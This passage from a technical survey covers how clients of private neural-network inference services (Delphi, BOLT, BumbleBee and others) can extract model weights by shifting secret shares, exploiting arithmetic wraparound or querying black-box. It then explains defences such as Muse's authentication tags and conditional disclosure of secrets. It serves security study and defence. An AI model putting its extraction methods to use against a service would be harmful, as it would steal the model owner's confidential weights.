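If the server uses the same order for every query, shuffling gives very little protection. The client recovers the network with its hidden units reordered, which doesn't change the network's outputs. A fresh order for each query would be a bigger obstacle, because bisection requires the client to probe the same unit about twenty times in a row. The client might get around this by repeating its queries and averaging the results, but the number of extra queries would presumably grow with the width of the layer.

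More recent attacks on shuffling target protocols in which the client sees the shuffled hidden values and computes the activation functions itself. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke the defence for two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. Kim and Lee broke it for image classifiers. Neither attack applies to Delphi, because its client does not see the hidden values.

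## Which protocol designs expose hidden values to the client

Share shifting requires a protocol in which the client takes part in the computation between layers and nothing ties the values it sends back to the values it received. The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues relies on much the same two properties. Designs that keep the client out of the middle of the network remove the first property, and authentication tags remove the second.

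### Hybrid protocols for image classifiers

MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi, CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah have both properties. The first three compute ReLU with garbled circuits, while CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah use a comparison protocol based on oblivious transfer. The attack works against either method because the client supplies its own share as an input and can supply a different number. SecureML also works on additive shares, but its designers meant it for two servers that don't collude, so the attack applies only if the client acts as one of them.

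Involving the client in the middle of the computation also helps make hybrids fast. Every operation on a homomorphic ciphertext increases the small random error, or noise, inside it, and after too many the ciphertext no longer decrypts correctly. When the client decrypts a masked value and later encrypts a new one, the noise drops back to its starting level. *BOLT*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues, relies on this to avoid bootstrapping, an operation with which the server refreshes a ciphertext without decrypting it. The paper calls bootstrapping "prohibitively expensive".

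### Transformer protocols

BOLT, a protocol for the language model BERT, uses the same hybrid pattern, computing the non-linear functions on additive shares. *BumbleBee*, by Lu, Huang and colleagues, also passes shares from layer to layer. It takes about 14 minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Newer hybrids keep this arrangement. In *EncFormer* (2026), the client decrypts masked values whenever the computation moves from encryption to shares, and in *OptiPrime* (2026), the parties exchange hidden values only in encrypted or shared form.

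All four protocols assume semi-honest parties. Pang and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that the parties have to trust each other to some extent because the server provides the service, and that semi-honest protocols are much more practical. The first reason is a better argument for a client to trust the server than for the server to trust its clients.

These protocols are structurally as exposed as Delphi. But Lehmkuhl and colleagues, and Chen and Fan, demonstrated their attacks on networks with ReLU, not on GELU, softmax or layer normalisation, the usual non-linear functions of a transformer. The argument that the attacks extend to these functions is based on how each one responds to a large shift in its input.

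GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, close to zero for very negative numbers and close to x for large positive ones. Lu and colleagues use this shape to compute it efficiently. Their version returns −0.00001 for any x below −5 and x − 0.00001 for any x above 3, with polynomials in between. Suppose the hidden value is −1.2, which GELU would turn into about −0.14. If the client adds 10 before the function and subtracts 10 afterwards, the result is 8.8 − 0.00001 − 10 = −1.20001, so the value passes through almost unchanged. If the client instead subtracts 10 beforehand, the output is −0.00001, to which the client can add any number it likes. Both of the tricks that work on ReLU therefore work on this GELU. They may work less well in other protocols. *Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) fits its polynomials to the inputs that normally occur, and a large shift might take the input outside that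 range.

Softmax turns a list of attention scores, which measure how much one token matters to another, into positive numbers that add up to 1. It has no linear range, so the client can't shift the scores into one as it can with a ReLU's input, but the client can overwrite the output. If the scores are 0.4, 1.1 and −0.3, adding 30 to the first makes the output (1, 0, 0) to twelve decimal places. Any other scores of ordinary size would give the same output, so the client knows the output without knowing the scores and can then shift it to any list it wants.

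Recovering the weights that lead into a softmax is harder. A client that has worked out two softmax outputs can take the logarithm of their ratio to get the difference between the two attention scores. But each score is a product of two weighted sums, so the equations for the weights are no longer linear.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of hidden values and divides by their spread. It also applies learned constants, which the client could treat as part of the next linear layer. Adding (1000, −1000, 1000, −1000) to the values (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, −0.5) gives (0.9999, −0.9998, 1.0001, −1.0002) after normalisation. The result would be nearly the same for any small starting values, so the client can overwrite this layer too. But it can't easily pass a hidden value through unchanged, because the original values survive only as deviations from 1 and −1 that are a thousand times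 smaller than before, and rounding would destroy most of their precision.

Two papers support the view that transformers are exposed, though neither runs the attack. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a protocol in which the client submits a hidden state, the output of a transformer layer, instead of tokens. A dishonest client could submit a state that no sequence of tokens would produce, and might learn weights from the result. The paper's remedy uses cryptographic commitments and proofs, and aborts the run if a proof fails. In their attack on GPT-2, Li and colleagues did not let the client alter hidden values, because altering them would break the semi-honest assumption and make the attack trivial.

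### Clients that see the hidden values

In the protocols that Li and colleagues attacked, the client computes the non-linear functions in plaintext, which makes transformer inference tens of times faster. But a client that sees a linear layer's inputs and outputs can solve for its weights while following the protocol, without shifting any values.

*Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a protocol for DNAGPT, a transformer that analyses DNA sequences. The client decrypts hidden values and computes the non-linear steps of layer normalisation, softmax and GELU. The protocol is meant to protect the client's genome. The paper does not claim that it keeps the model confidential, since a determined client could recover the weights a few layers at a time.

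Some of these protocols shuffle values as a defence. In Li and colleagues' attack, the client undoes the shuffling by sending the same prompt many times. Each run produces the values in a new order, with tiny random errors from the protocol's rounding, so the client matches each value with the closest one from another run. It then solves linear equations to find the weights. The attack on GPT-2 took about 49,000 queries. Li and colleagues estimate that these would cost under a dollar, but they use the rates of an ordinary prediction service, and private inference would cost more. After at most six minutes of further training, the stolen model predicted text almost as well as the original.

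### Handing the client's role to other servers

In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers run the whole protocol, and the client only sends each a share of its input. *PUMA* (2023) uses three computing parties in a similar way. Because the client takes no part in the computation between layers, it cannot shift a value there. This protection depends on the client not controlling or colluding with a computing party, and PUMA allows the client to act as one.

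*SECO* (Chen and Khisti, 2024) involves the client only in the first layers, which a gateway server holds, while other servers compute the rest. This shortens the client's online participation by up to 9.9 times compared with Delphi and hides the structure of the later layers. But the protocol extends Delphi's and is designed for semi-honest parties, so the client can presumably still shift shares in the first layers.

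### One garbled circuit for the whole network

Delphi's server garbles each ReLU layer separately, and the client chooses new labels for every layer. If the server instead garbles the entire network as one circuit, the client chooses labels only once, for its input. After that, it can't flip a bit because it has only one label per wire. Choosing false labels at the start only changes the client's input, which it was free to do anyway. The oblivious transfer must also be secure against a dishonest receiver, which might otherwise get both labels for a wire.

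Chen and Fan list this design, which DeepSecure and XONN use, as one way to prevent their attack, but note that it requires more communication. Much of that communication comes from the linear layers, because each multiplication becomes hundreds of logic gates. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications per image. At roughly 250 AND gates for a 16-bit multiplication and 32 bytes per garbled AND gate, the server would have to send about 14 terabytes for every prediction, since each one needs a new circuit. XONN avoids most of this by restricting weights and hidden values to 1 and −1, so that garbled multiplication needs almost no communication, but the network must be trained with that restriction.

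### Fully homomorphic evaluation

The client can also encrypt its input and send it to the server, which runs every layer on ciphertexts, usually with polynomials in place of the non-linear functions, and returns an encrypted result. The client receives nothing in between, so it has no secret share to shift. Chen and Khisti note that such designs also hide the model's architecture, which hybrid protocols reveal.

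Without the client's help, the server has to refresh the noise by bootstrapping or choose parameters large enough to avoid bootstrapping. The non-interactive version of Galanopoulos and colleagues' protocol completed one of DNAGPT's 12 blocks, but exceeded 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory when they configured it to run blocks in sequence. The interactive version, in which the client computes the non-linear steps, ran the whole model in about 10 gigabytes and took 6,683 seconds, nearly two hours, for one input of 103 tokens. They stress that the memory limit applies to their software and settings, and that another system, THOR, has run a complete transformer without interaction.

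*RobPI* describes fully homomorphic inference as safer against layer-by-layer extraction. However, the paper's PI-Attack still works against this kind of inference when the server returns scores, because the client changes only its input.

### Circuit privacy

A client of a fully homomorphic service can still send malformed keys or ciphertexts. It usually generates all the keys, including the evaluation keys the server uses to multiply and bootstrap. Whether malformed keys or ciphertexts help the client depends on whether the service provides circuit privacy, which means that a returned ciphertext reveals only the function's output on the encrypted input. Delphi requires this property, which is also called function privacy.

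Lu and colleagues note that the noise in a ciphertext can leak information about the computation. Suppose a scheme stores a message m as 1,000,000·m plus some noise, under a mask that only the key holder can remove. The client encrypts 2 with a noise of 3, which gives 2,000,003 under the mask. The server multiplies this by its secret weight, 7, and hides the product by subtracting a random number, 5, stored as 5,000,000. The client removes the mask and sees 9,000,021. It can't work out the weight from the 9 because it doesn't know the random number, but it can divide the new noise, 21, by the original noise, 3, to get the weight, 7.

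To prevent this leak, the server can use noise flooding, which adds a random number much larger than the noise of any honest computation. A number up to 10,000 in either direction, for example, hides the 21 almost completely. But a dishonest client can encrypt 2 with a noise of 100,000. It then decrypts a number within 10,000 of 9,700,000 and can again tell that the weight is 7. So this flooding provides circuit privacy only if the client forms its ciphertexts honestly. The same problem can arise in a hybrid such as Delphi, whose client also sends the server a ciphertext, E(r).

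Malformed evaluation keys might do more damage, because the server uses them throughout the network. They could distort hidden values between layers, although the client would struggle to target a particular unit.

One remedy is for the client to prove in zero knowledge that its keys and ciphertexts are well formed and the noise is within bounds, without revealing the secret key or the input. Noise flooding is then enough. The client can prove this about its keys once, but has to prove it about its ciphertexts for every query. The other remedy is a scheme with malicious circuit privacy, in which the reply reveals no more than the function's output on some valid input, even if the key or ciphertext is malformed. General methods for building these schemes exist, but they add work to an already slow computation.

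| Design | Client's role between layers | Exposure to share shifting | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with ReLU (Gazelle, Delphi, Cheetah) | Holds and returns shares | Yes, demonstrated | Malformed ciphertexts |
| Hybrid transformer protocol (BOLT, BumbleBee) | Holds and returns shares | Yes, by argument | Malformed ciphertexts |
| Client computes non-linear functions in the clear | Sees and returns hidden values | Shifting unnecessary | Honest runs reveal the weights |
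| Several servers (FuseFSS, PUMA) | None | No, unless the client is a computing party | Collusion |
| Single garbled circuit | Evaluates gates on labels | No | Weak oblivious transfer, ordinary queries |
| Fully homomorphic evaluation | None | No | Malformed keys or ciphertexts, ordinary queries |

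## What ordinary queries reveal without any deviation

Even under a protocol with malicious security, a client can still learn about the weights from black-box queries, so shifting shares helps an attacker only as far as it improves on those queries. It moderately reduces the number of queries needed for a small, fully connected network that returns its scores, and reduces it much more for convolutional networks and for deep networks that return only labels.

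### What counts as a copy

The easiest thing to steal is the model's behaviour on typical inputs. The client collects the model's answers and trains a substitute to reproduce them. AI companies accuse rivals of copying their language models this way. The substitute can have a different architecture, and it will make some different mistakes. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) notes that differential privacy, a training technique that protects individual training records, does not prevent this copying. To prevent it, the server would have to restrict its answers or add noise to them.

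A functionally equivalent copy has to match the original on unusual inputs too, though in practice attackers settle for a small error on most inputs. Outputs alone can't reveal the exact weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs, as reordering and rescaling the toy network showed earlier. Ordinary queries also can't reveal the weights of a unit that never switches on, since it contributes nothing to any output, but a client that shifts shares can switch the unit on and measure its weights.

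A copy may agree closely with the original without having the same weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combined partly extracted weights with training on labels. For their two smallest networks, the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.9% to 99.92% of new inputs. They also found that agreement could be high even when the signs of many recovered weights were less accurate. On two networks that classify small photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, even though the attack used gradients and hidden values that a real client would not have.

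### Reading weights from a bend

Black-box extraction relies on the fact that a ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces. Take the toy network with W1 = [[2, −1], [−3, 1]] and W2 = [1, 2], fix its second input at 1, and vary the first input, x₁. The score is

ReLU(2·x₁ − 1) + 2·ReLU(−3·x₁ + 1).

It falls with a slope of −6 until x₁ reaches 1/3, stays flat until 1/2, and then rises with a slope of 2. The slope changes exactly where one of the two ReLUs switches on or off. (The literature calls such an input a critical point, a term that Chen and Fan use for a tie between classes. "Switching point" avoids the confusion.)

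The client can find a switching point by comparing slopes at the two ends of a line and narrowing the interval in between. It then measures how sharply the score bends there in different directions. For a switching point X, a direction Δ and a small step ε, the bend is

[f(X + εΔ) + f(X − εΔ) − 2·f(X)] / ε.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* that this equals |w·Δ| times a constant, where w is the list of weights leading into the unit that switches. All other units behave linearly near X, so their contributions cancel.

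At X = (0.5, 1), where hidden unit 1 switches, the bend is 2 in the direction (1, 0) and 1 in the direction (0, 1), so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. In the direction (1, 1) the bend is 1. It would have been 3 if the weights had the same sign, so they have opposite signs. The client therefore knows that w is a multiple of (2, −1).

The client doesn't yet know the sign of that multiple. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by z, which is linear, so flipping the sign of all a unit's weights would still bend the score in the same place and by the same amount. The client has to determine the sign in a separate step.

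Once the client knows the first layer completely, it can calculate that layer's outputs and treat them as inputs to the next. Unlike a share-shifting client, it can't set those outputs freely, because it can only reach them through the first layer. Each switching point also gives information only about weights from units that are on at that point, so the client has to combine partial results from many points.

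### From three layers to eight

In their 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues worked out the signs largely by trying combinations, so the time could double with each extra unit in a layer. In their slides, they claim that an attacker with query access can extract the hidden parameters, but limit this claim to small, fully connected ReLU networks with a few layers, 64-bit arithmetic, and fully precise inputs and outputs.

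Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential search for signs in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). They reported extracting a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each and about 1.2 million parameters. But they assumed that the attacker already knew the magnitudes of the weights, and the 2020 method for recovering them failed beyond the third layer in later tests.

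Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, identified two obstacles to extracting deeper layers. The client's inputs may move the hidden values there in too few independent ways to determine all the weights, and switching points from later layers can look as if they belong to the layer under attack. After correcting for both, they extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, much deeper than before, using only inputs and scores. Their clearest result is for a tiny network with eight units in each hidden layer, where the relative output error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space.

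### When the server returns only a label

Without scores, the client can't measure slopes, but it can still find inputs where the label changes. Together these inputs form a surface called the decision boundary, which is flat as long as no ReLU switches and bends where one does. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) follows the boundary until it bends and measures its direction on both sides. One bend leaves a range of possible weights. Two bends from the same first-layer unit are normally enough to fix its weights up to scale and sign, so the attacker has to group the bends by unit.

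Researchers presented a label-only attack at Eurocrypt 2025 as the first whose number of queries and running time both grow polynomially with the size of the network. The earlier label-only attack took exponential time and had handled at most four hidden units. The new one extracted 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with four hidden layers.

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out, however, that besides labels, that experiment relied on internal information such as gradients and the identity of the unit behind each bend. The paper estimates that sorting the bends for the first layer alone would have taken the original method about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. The paper's method processed that layer in just over six hours, though it too used gradients to find the bends.

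Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) raised a more basic objection in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* The attack has to observe each unit switching on or off, and some units almost never switch. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per layer and found that the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth. If a unit switches off for one input in a billion, a client with a million queries will probably never see this.

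Leaving an always-off unit out of the copy does no harm, but an always-on unit affects everything after it, so leaving it out causes an error in the next layer that extra queries don't remove. Ito and colleagues partly solve this. An always-on ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the unit is a linear function of its inputs, and the attacker can infer its effect from switching points in the next layer. The copy then gives the right outputs as long as the unit stays on. A share-shifting client avoids this problem because it can push any unit past zero.

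In 2026, Ito and colleagues extracted trained deep networks from labels alone. These were the networks mentioned earlier, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Their method determines the signs by reusing bends that the attacker has already collected, so this step normally needs no additional queries.

Recovering wider networks still takes a very large number of queries. Chen and colleagues attacked one with four hidden layers of 64 units, again using only labels. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second 1.8 billion. On the third, they recovered only 26 of the 64 units after 4.9 billion queries. These counts exclude the queries needed to find the signs.

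### Convolutional networks and smooth activations

Several 2026 attacks target LeNet-5, a small convolutional classifier. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) used labels alone to attack a version with average pooling. Extracting its second convolutional layer took about 5.4 billion queries and 191 hours. Chen and colleagues extracted both convolutional layers of a max-pooling version in under 13 hours, with 2.1 billion label queries. These two layers have only about 2,600 parameters in total. An earlier attack on the same layers used scores and took 164 million queries.

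Hiding the architecture doesn't help much. Shen and colleagues recover it by guessing the width of each layer. If the guess is too large, the weights they recover for the next layer end in a run of zeros, and the number of zeros equals the overestimate. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for convolutional networks, recovering every tested architecture exactly with few extra queries. This matters mainly for fully homomorphic services, since the client of a hybrid protocol usually knows the architecture.

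Smooth activation functions such as GELU have no kinks for an attacker to find, but *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smoothness does not provide effective protection. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends label-only attacks to activations other than ReLU.

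Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle. The attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* needed 64-bit arithmetic, and the paper says much deeper networks may need more. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) therefore considers such attacks inapplicable to the networks it targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute with 16-bit numbers. Private inference protocols also tend to use low-precision numbers, which should protect them from these attacks, but the way they handle those numbers creates a new leak.

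### When the protocol's arithmetic leaks

Suppose a protocol encodes decimals as 32-bit integers, with 12 binary digits after the point. Before the protocol rescales it, the product of two such numbers has 24 digits after the point and eight in front, including the sign. This format can hold values from −128 to just under 128. A sum of 130 wraps around to −126 without an error message.

With normal inputs, the values in a well-designed protocol stay within its numeric range. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract weights by choosing abnormal inputs that make hidden values overflow and wrap around, then looking for sudden jumps in the output. The client still follows every step of the protocol.

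A simplified example shows how a jump in the output reveals a weight. Suppose a hidden value y = 2·x₁ − x₂ passes through a smooth activation function. If the client keeps x₂ at 0 and increases x₁, the output changes gradually until x₁ = 64, where y reaches 128 and wraps to −128. The client knows the limit is 128, so it can calculate the weight's size as 128 / 64 = 2. If it keeps x₁ at 0 and increases x₂, the jump comes just after 128, so the other weight's size is 1. The activation function doesn't need a kink, because the wraparound causes the jump.

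Zhang and colleagues recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activations this way, at much lower precision than earlier work. They say the attack by Asselineau and colleagues needs high precision and may recover only some of the parameters. The difference probably comes from the size of the signal, since a jump from 128 to −128 is visible in low-precision numbers but a slight change in curvature is not.

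The full recovery applies to unbounded activations, such as GELU, which can pass large values to the next layer. A bounded function like the sigmoid always outputs a number between 0 and 1, so the client would struggle to make later layers overflow. This may be why the result is limited to unbounded activations.

The paper also covers expansive networks, whose layers get wider. If ten inputs feed a layer of 50 units, small changes to the inputs can move the layer's 50 values in at most ten independent directions, so a single switching point can't determine all the weights that lead out of those units. Zhang and colleagues combine information from several points to fill in the rest. They also improve Neuron Wiggle, a standard method for finding signs, by calculating the best direction to change the input in. On their benchmark, the improved method got every sign right with 30% to 74% fewer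 queries. They tested the attack on eight networks for classifying small photographs and eight expansive ones.

Malicious security does not prevent the wraparound attack. If a protocol's security proof compares it with a trusted party that runs the network in modular arithmetic, the trusted party's answers contain the same jumps. The server has to make overflow impossible by checking that inputs are within bounds and using a number range large enough for every hidden value those inputs could produce. A larger range slows the protocol. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that secure inference can restrict which inputs a user may send, so the input check is possible in principle.

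### "Malicious" clients that only choose their inputs

*RobPI* claims to be secure against malicious clients, but the clients it considers follow the protocol. In its PI-Attack, a client alters a picture slightly until the model misclassifies it, for example so that a face-recognition system accepts the client as an administrator. The client breaks the picture into patterns and works through them from broad shading to fine detail. It adds a small amount of each pattern and, if the correct class's score doesn't fall, subtracts that amount instead. The changes get smaller as the patterns get finer.

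*RobPI* reports that PI-Attack needs three to eight times fewer queries than the best attacks on unencrypted services, and presents this as a danger of semi-honest private inference. That interpretation seems doubtful, because the saving appears to come from the order of the search and the size of the steps, which would work just as well on an unencrypted service.

The defence is to add random noise to the scores, so that the client often misjudges whether a change helped. If a change lowers the score by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, comparing two noisy answers gives the wrong result about 36% of the time. The client could reduce the noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, so *RobPI* uses noise whose average isn't zero and adds it in the last two layers. This may not be enough, since a constant offset cancels when the client compares two averages. In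 the paper's experiments, the defence cut the attack's success rate by about 92% and raised its number of queries more than tenfold.

"Secure against malicious clients" can describe two unrelated properties. The noise in *RobPI* does not force a client to use its own shares, and a protocol that does force this will still return correct scores for a doctored picture.

### How much deviating adds

The table compares extraction with and without share shifting. The figures for LeNet-5 cover its convolutional layers only.

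| Attack | Client's access | Output needed | Depth reached | Queries per parameter | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse paper's attack | Can change its shares | Scores | 10 layers | 1 ÷ number of classes | Exact apart from rounding |
| SEEK, Chen and Fan | Can change its shares | Label | ResNet-18 | 46 | Average weight error of 0.004% |
| 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues | Inputs only | Scores | 3 hidden layers | 24 to 312 | Largest error below 10⁻⁸ |
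| Earlier attack on LeNet-5 | Inputs only | Scores | 2 convolutional layers | 64,000 | Largest error 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| LeNet-5, Chen and colleagues | Inputs only | Label | 2 convolutional layers | 810,000 | Largest error 10⁻¹¹ |

The label-only black-box attack on LeNet-5 used nearly 18,000 times as many queries per parameter as SEEK did on a far larger network. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a convolutional layer has few parameters relative to its computation. But the black-box attacks benefited from 64-bit arithmetic, which also explains their high precision. They would do worse against a protocol with lower-precision numbers, unless the client could exploit wraparound.

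A server can also make extraction harder by rounding its scores or limiting the number of queries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that rounding makes the model less useful, and that a service can enforce query limits without learning who its users are. A limit of 10,000 queries per client would have stopped all six extractions from 2020, which each took at least 65,500 queries. But a client that shifts shares needs only 7,940 queries to extract all 79,400 weights of the earlier ten-class network. The limit would protect that network only if the protocol also prevented the client from shifting its shares.

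## How MUSE holds the client to its own values

Share shifting works against Delphi because the client receives a number in one step and can use a different number in the next. Muse, the protocol that Lehmkuhl and colleagues built after finding the attack, keeps Delphi's structure and adds a secret tag to each number the client carries over. The tags let the server detect a changed number without learning the number itself. Muse provides client-malicious security, so it still relies on the server to follow the protocol.

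### Tags the client can't forge

The server draws a secret random key a between 0 and p − 1. The tag of a number x is a·x modulo p, and the parties hold additive shares of the tag just as they hold shares of x. To check a number, the server adds up the shares of the tag and compares the result with a·x.

If the client adds d to its share of x, the correct tag becomes

a·(x + d) = a·x + a·d.

The client must therefore add a·d to its share of the tag. It chose d, but it doesn't know a.

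In the one-weight example, p is 101 and the client's share of the linear layer's output is 4. Muse tags this share because the client could misreport it. If the key is 7, the tag is 7·4 = 28. The tag is split between the server, which keeps a random 60, and the client, which gets 69, because 60 + 69 = 129, or 28 modulo 101. The client earlier claimed to hold 34 instead of 4, a shift of 30, to get a hidden value of −15 through the ReLU. The tag of 34 is 7·34 = 238, or 36 modulo 101, so the client would now also have to change its 69 to 77.

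The client can't infer the key from the 69, because every possible key is consistent with it for some value of the server's share, so the client has to guess. If it adds 30 to its share of the tag, the check passes only if the key is 1, and if it adds 90, only if the key is 3. Each guess is right for exactly one of the 101 possible keys, so the client succeeds with probability 1/101, or 1/p in general, however much computing power it has.

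A chance of 1 in 101 is far too high, especially since a client that guesses correctly once can work out the key by dividing the change in the tag by the change in the number. It can then make any number of shifts under that key. A server should therefore draw a new key for each prediction.

Cryptographers often aim for a failure probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. SIMC 2.0 uses a 44-bit prime, which puts 1/p between one in 9 trillion and one in 18 trillion. The paper states the bound as 2 to the power of −⌊log p⌋, which is slightly looser. The server could not see share shifting in Delphi, but it does see each failed guess, so it can cut off the client long before a guess is likely to succeed.

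Protocols with full malicious security have to split the key between the parties, because neither can be trusted with it. In the client-malicious setting, the server can hold the whole key. *VerifyML* (2022), a system for checking whether a model is fair, uses the same kind of tag to catch a dishonest model owner, and the other party picks the key.

### Tagging a linear layer

Muse attaches the tags during preprocessing, while the parties run the encrypted part of each linear layer. According to Xu and colleagues, who describe how the tags are produced, Muse's successor *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) keeps this part of the design.

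As in Delphi, the client encrypts its random mask r and sends E(r). In MUSE, it also sends a zero-knowledge proof that it formed the ciphertext properly and knows the plaintext. The proof is meant to rule out malformed ciphertexts, such as the earlier one whose oversized noise revealed a weight. In SIMC 2.0, the parties also generate the client's encryption keys with a one-time secure two-party protocol.

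The server computes E(W·r − s), as in Delphi. It then uses its key to compute the encrypted tags of r and of W·r − s, subtracts a fresh random number from each, and keeps those random numbers as its shares of the tags. The client decrypts the replies to get W·r − s and its own shares of the tags.

The client may choose any r, since r is only a mask. But once it has sent E(r), the tags bind it to that r and to the result.

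The ReLU circuit takes two numbers from the client: its share W·r − s and the next mask r′. The second needs a tag as well, because the attack on Delphi shifts r′ to undo the first shift after the ReLU. It gets one when the parties preprocess the next linear layer, where r′ plays the part of r. With W = 3, s = 15 and a key of 7, the example looks like this:

| Client's number | Tag | Server's share of tag | Client's share of tag |
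|---|---|---|---|
| r = 40 | 280 = 78 | 20 | 58 |
| W·r − s = 4 | 28 | 60 | 69 |
| r′ = 90 | 630 = 24 | 50 | 75 |

Fang and colleagues accordingly describe Muse as Delphi with checks on what the client feeds into each non-linear layer and on what comes out.

### Why oblivious transfer can't make the check

The garbled circuit works on bits, so the client has to exchange its tagged numbers for wire labels. In Delphi, the client does this by oblivious transfer, one bit at a time. With p = 101, each number takes seven bits. The client's 4 is 0000100, but a cheating client can instead ask for the labels of 0100010, which is 34.

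Making the oblivious transfer maliciously secure wouldn't help, because that ensures only that the client gets one label from each pair, which is already true of a client that asks for 34. The server can't inspect the client's choices either, because they would reveal the client's share, which the server could add to its own to get the hidden value. The tag also belongs to the whole number modulo 101, while oblivious transfer handles seven separate bits.

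Checking the tag inside the garbled circuit would require the circuit to multiply the client's number by the key using logic gates. Xu and colleagues note that the traffic for such a multiplication grows with the square of the number's length, and every ReLU would need the check for both of the client's numbers. In arithmetic modulo p, the same multiplication is a single operation.

### Conditional disclosure of secrets

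At this point, Muse replaces oblivious transfer with conditional disclosure of secrets (CDS), in which one party gets a secret only if some hidden data satisfy a condition. Here the secrets are the wire labels, and the condition is that the bits whose labels the client asks for match its tagged number.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues' code has separate parts for producing multiplication triples, putting the client's inputs into tagged shares, and running the CDS protocol. A simplified protocol built from these parts could work as follows.

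The client splits its number x into bits b₀ to b₆ and shares each bit with the server in tagged form. Working only on shares, the parties compute

e = (b₀ + 2·b₁ + 4·b₂ + … + 64·b₆) − x,

where x is the number that already has a tag from the linear layer. If the bits match the number, e is zero. The parties also compute b·(b − 1) for each bit, which is zero only if b is 0 or 1. Without this second test, a client could enter 4 as b₀ and leave the other bits at zero.

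For each wire, the server has two labels, L₀ and L₁. The parties compute shares of

L₀ + b·(L₁ − L₀) + ρ·e,

where ρ is a random number that the server draws afresh for each label. (They mask the label with the results of the second test in the same way.) The server then sends its share to the client, which adds its own.

For an honest client, e is zero, so the formula gives L₀ if b is 0 and L₁ if b is 1. A client that enters the bits of 34 makes e equal to 30. It gets a label plus 30·ρ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and can't use it to evaluate the garbled circuit. The client might try to subtract 30 from its share of e, but e has a tag too, so the client would again have to guess the key.

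### Multiplication triples

The CDS protocol needs many multiplications of hidden numbers. Each party can add its own additive shares separately, but multiplication is harder because the product of two sums contains terms that mix one party's share with the other's.

The usual solution is a multiplication triple, also called a Beaver triple. This is a set of three hidden numbers u, v and z, where u and v are random and z = u·v. The parties hold shares of all three. To multiply b by c, they reveal b − u and c − v, which look random because u and v are. Then

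b·c = z + (b − u)·v + (c − v)·u + (b − u)·(c − v).

Both parties know the two differences, so each can compute its share of this sum without further help.

Suppose b = 1 and a wire's labels are 22 and 83, so L₁ − L₀ = 61. The triple is u = 10, v = 50 and z = 500, which is 96 modulo 101. The parties reveal 1 − 10 = −9 and 61 − 50 = 11. The formula gives 96 − 450 + 110 − 99 = −343, or 61 modulo 101. Adding L₀ gives 83, the label for 1.

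The triples carry tags so a client can't lie about its share when the parties reveal a difference. The parties must also use each triple only once, for the same reason that Delphi's client needs a new mask for every prediction.

This uses many triples. In the simplified protocol, with a 44-bit prime, the client needs 88 labels for its two numbers at each ReLU. A 128-bit label doesn't fit into one number modulo a 44-bit prime, so the parties handle it in three pieces. Each ReLU therefore takes 264 multiplications for the labels and 88 to test the bits, not counting those that involve ρ. A network with 30,000 ReLUs would need more than ten million triples for one prediction. The benchmark in Muse's code can be set to produce ten million.

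Making triples quickly is therefore important, and Lehmkuhl and colleagues report a method 8 to 12.5 times faster than existing techniques. Part of this speedup probably comes from the client-malicious setting. In the version Xu and colleagues use, the client encrypts its shares of u and v and proves that the ciphertexts are valid. The server computes the product and the tags under encryption and returns them. Because the server follows the protocol and knows the key, only the client has to prove anything.

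### What is left for the client to do online

The parties finish all of this before the client has an input. The online phase then runs almost exactly as in Delphi, and the garbled circuit provides most of the protection. The client has one label per wire, so it can evaluate the circuit only on the numbers that passed the CDS check. It could still try to lie about the result, so in the general procedure that Xu and colleagues describe, it returns the result with a hash of the output labels. To flip a bit, the client would need the other label for that wire, a 128-bit random string that it has never seen.

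The client can still change its input or stop halfway, which malicious security allows. It can also add up the final scores wrongly, but this affects only its own result.

Chen and Fan's label-only attack should also fail, because the same tags and CDS protocol can check the client's shares of the scores before the argmax step.

### Costs and baselines

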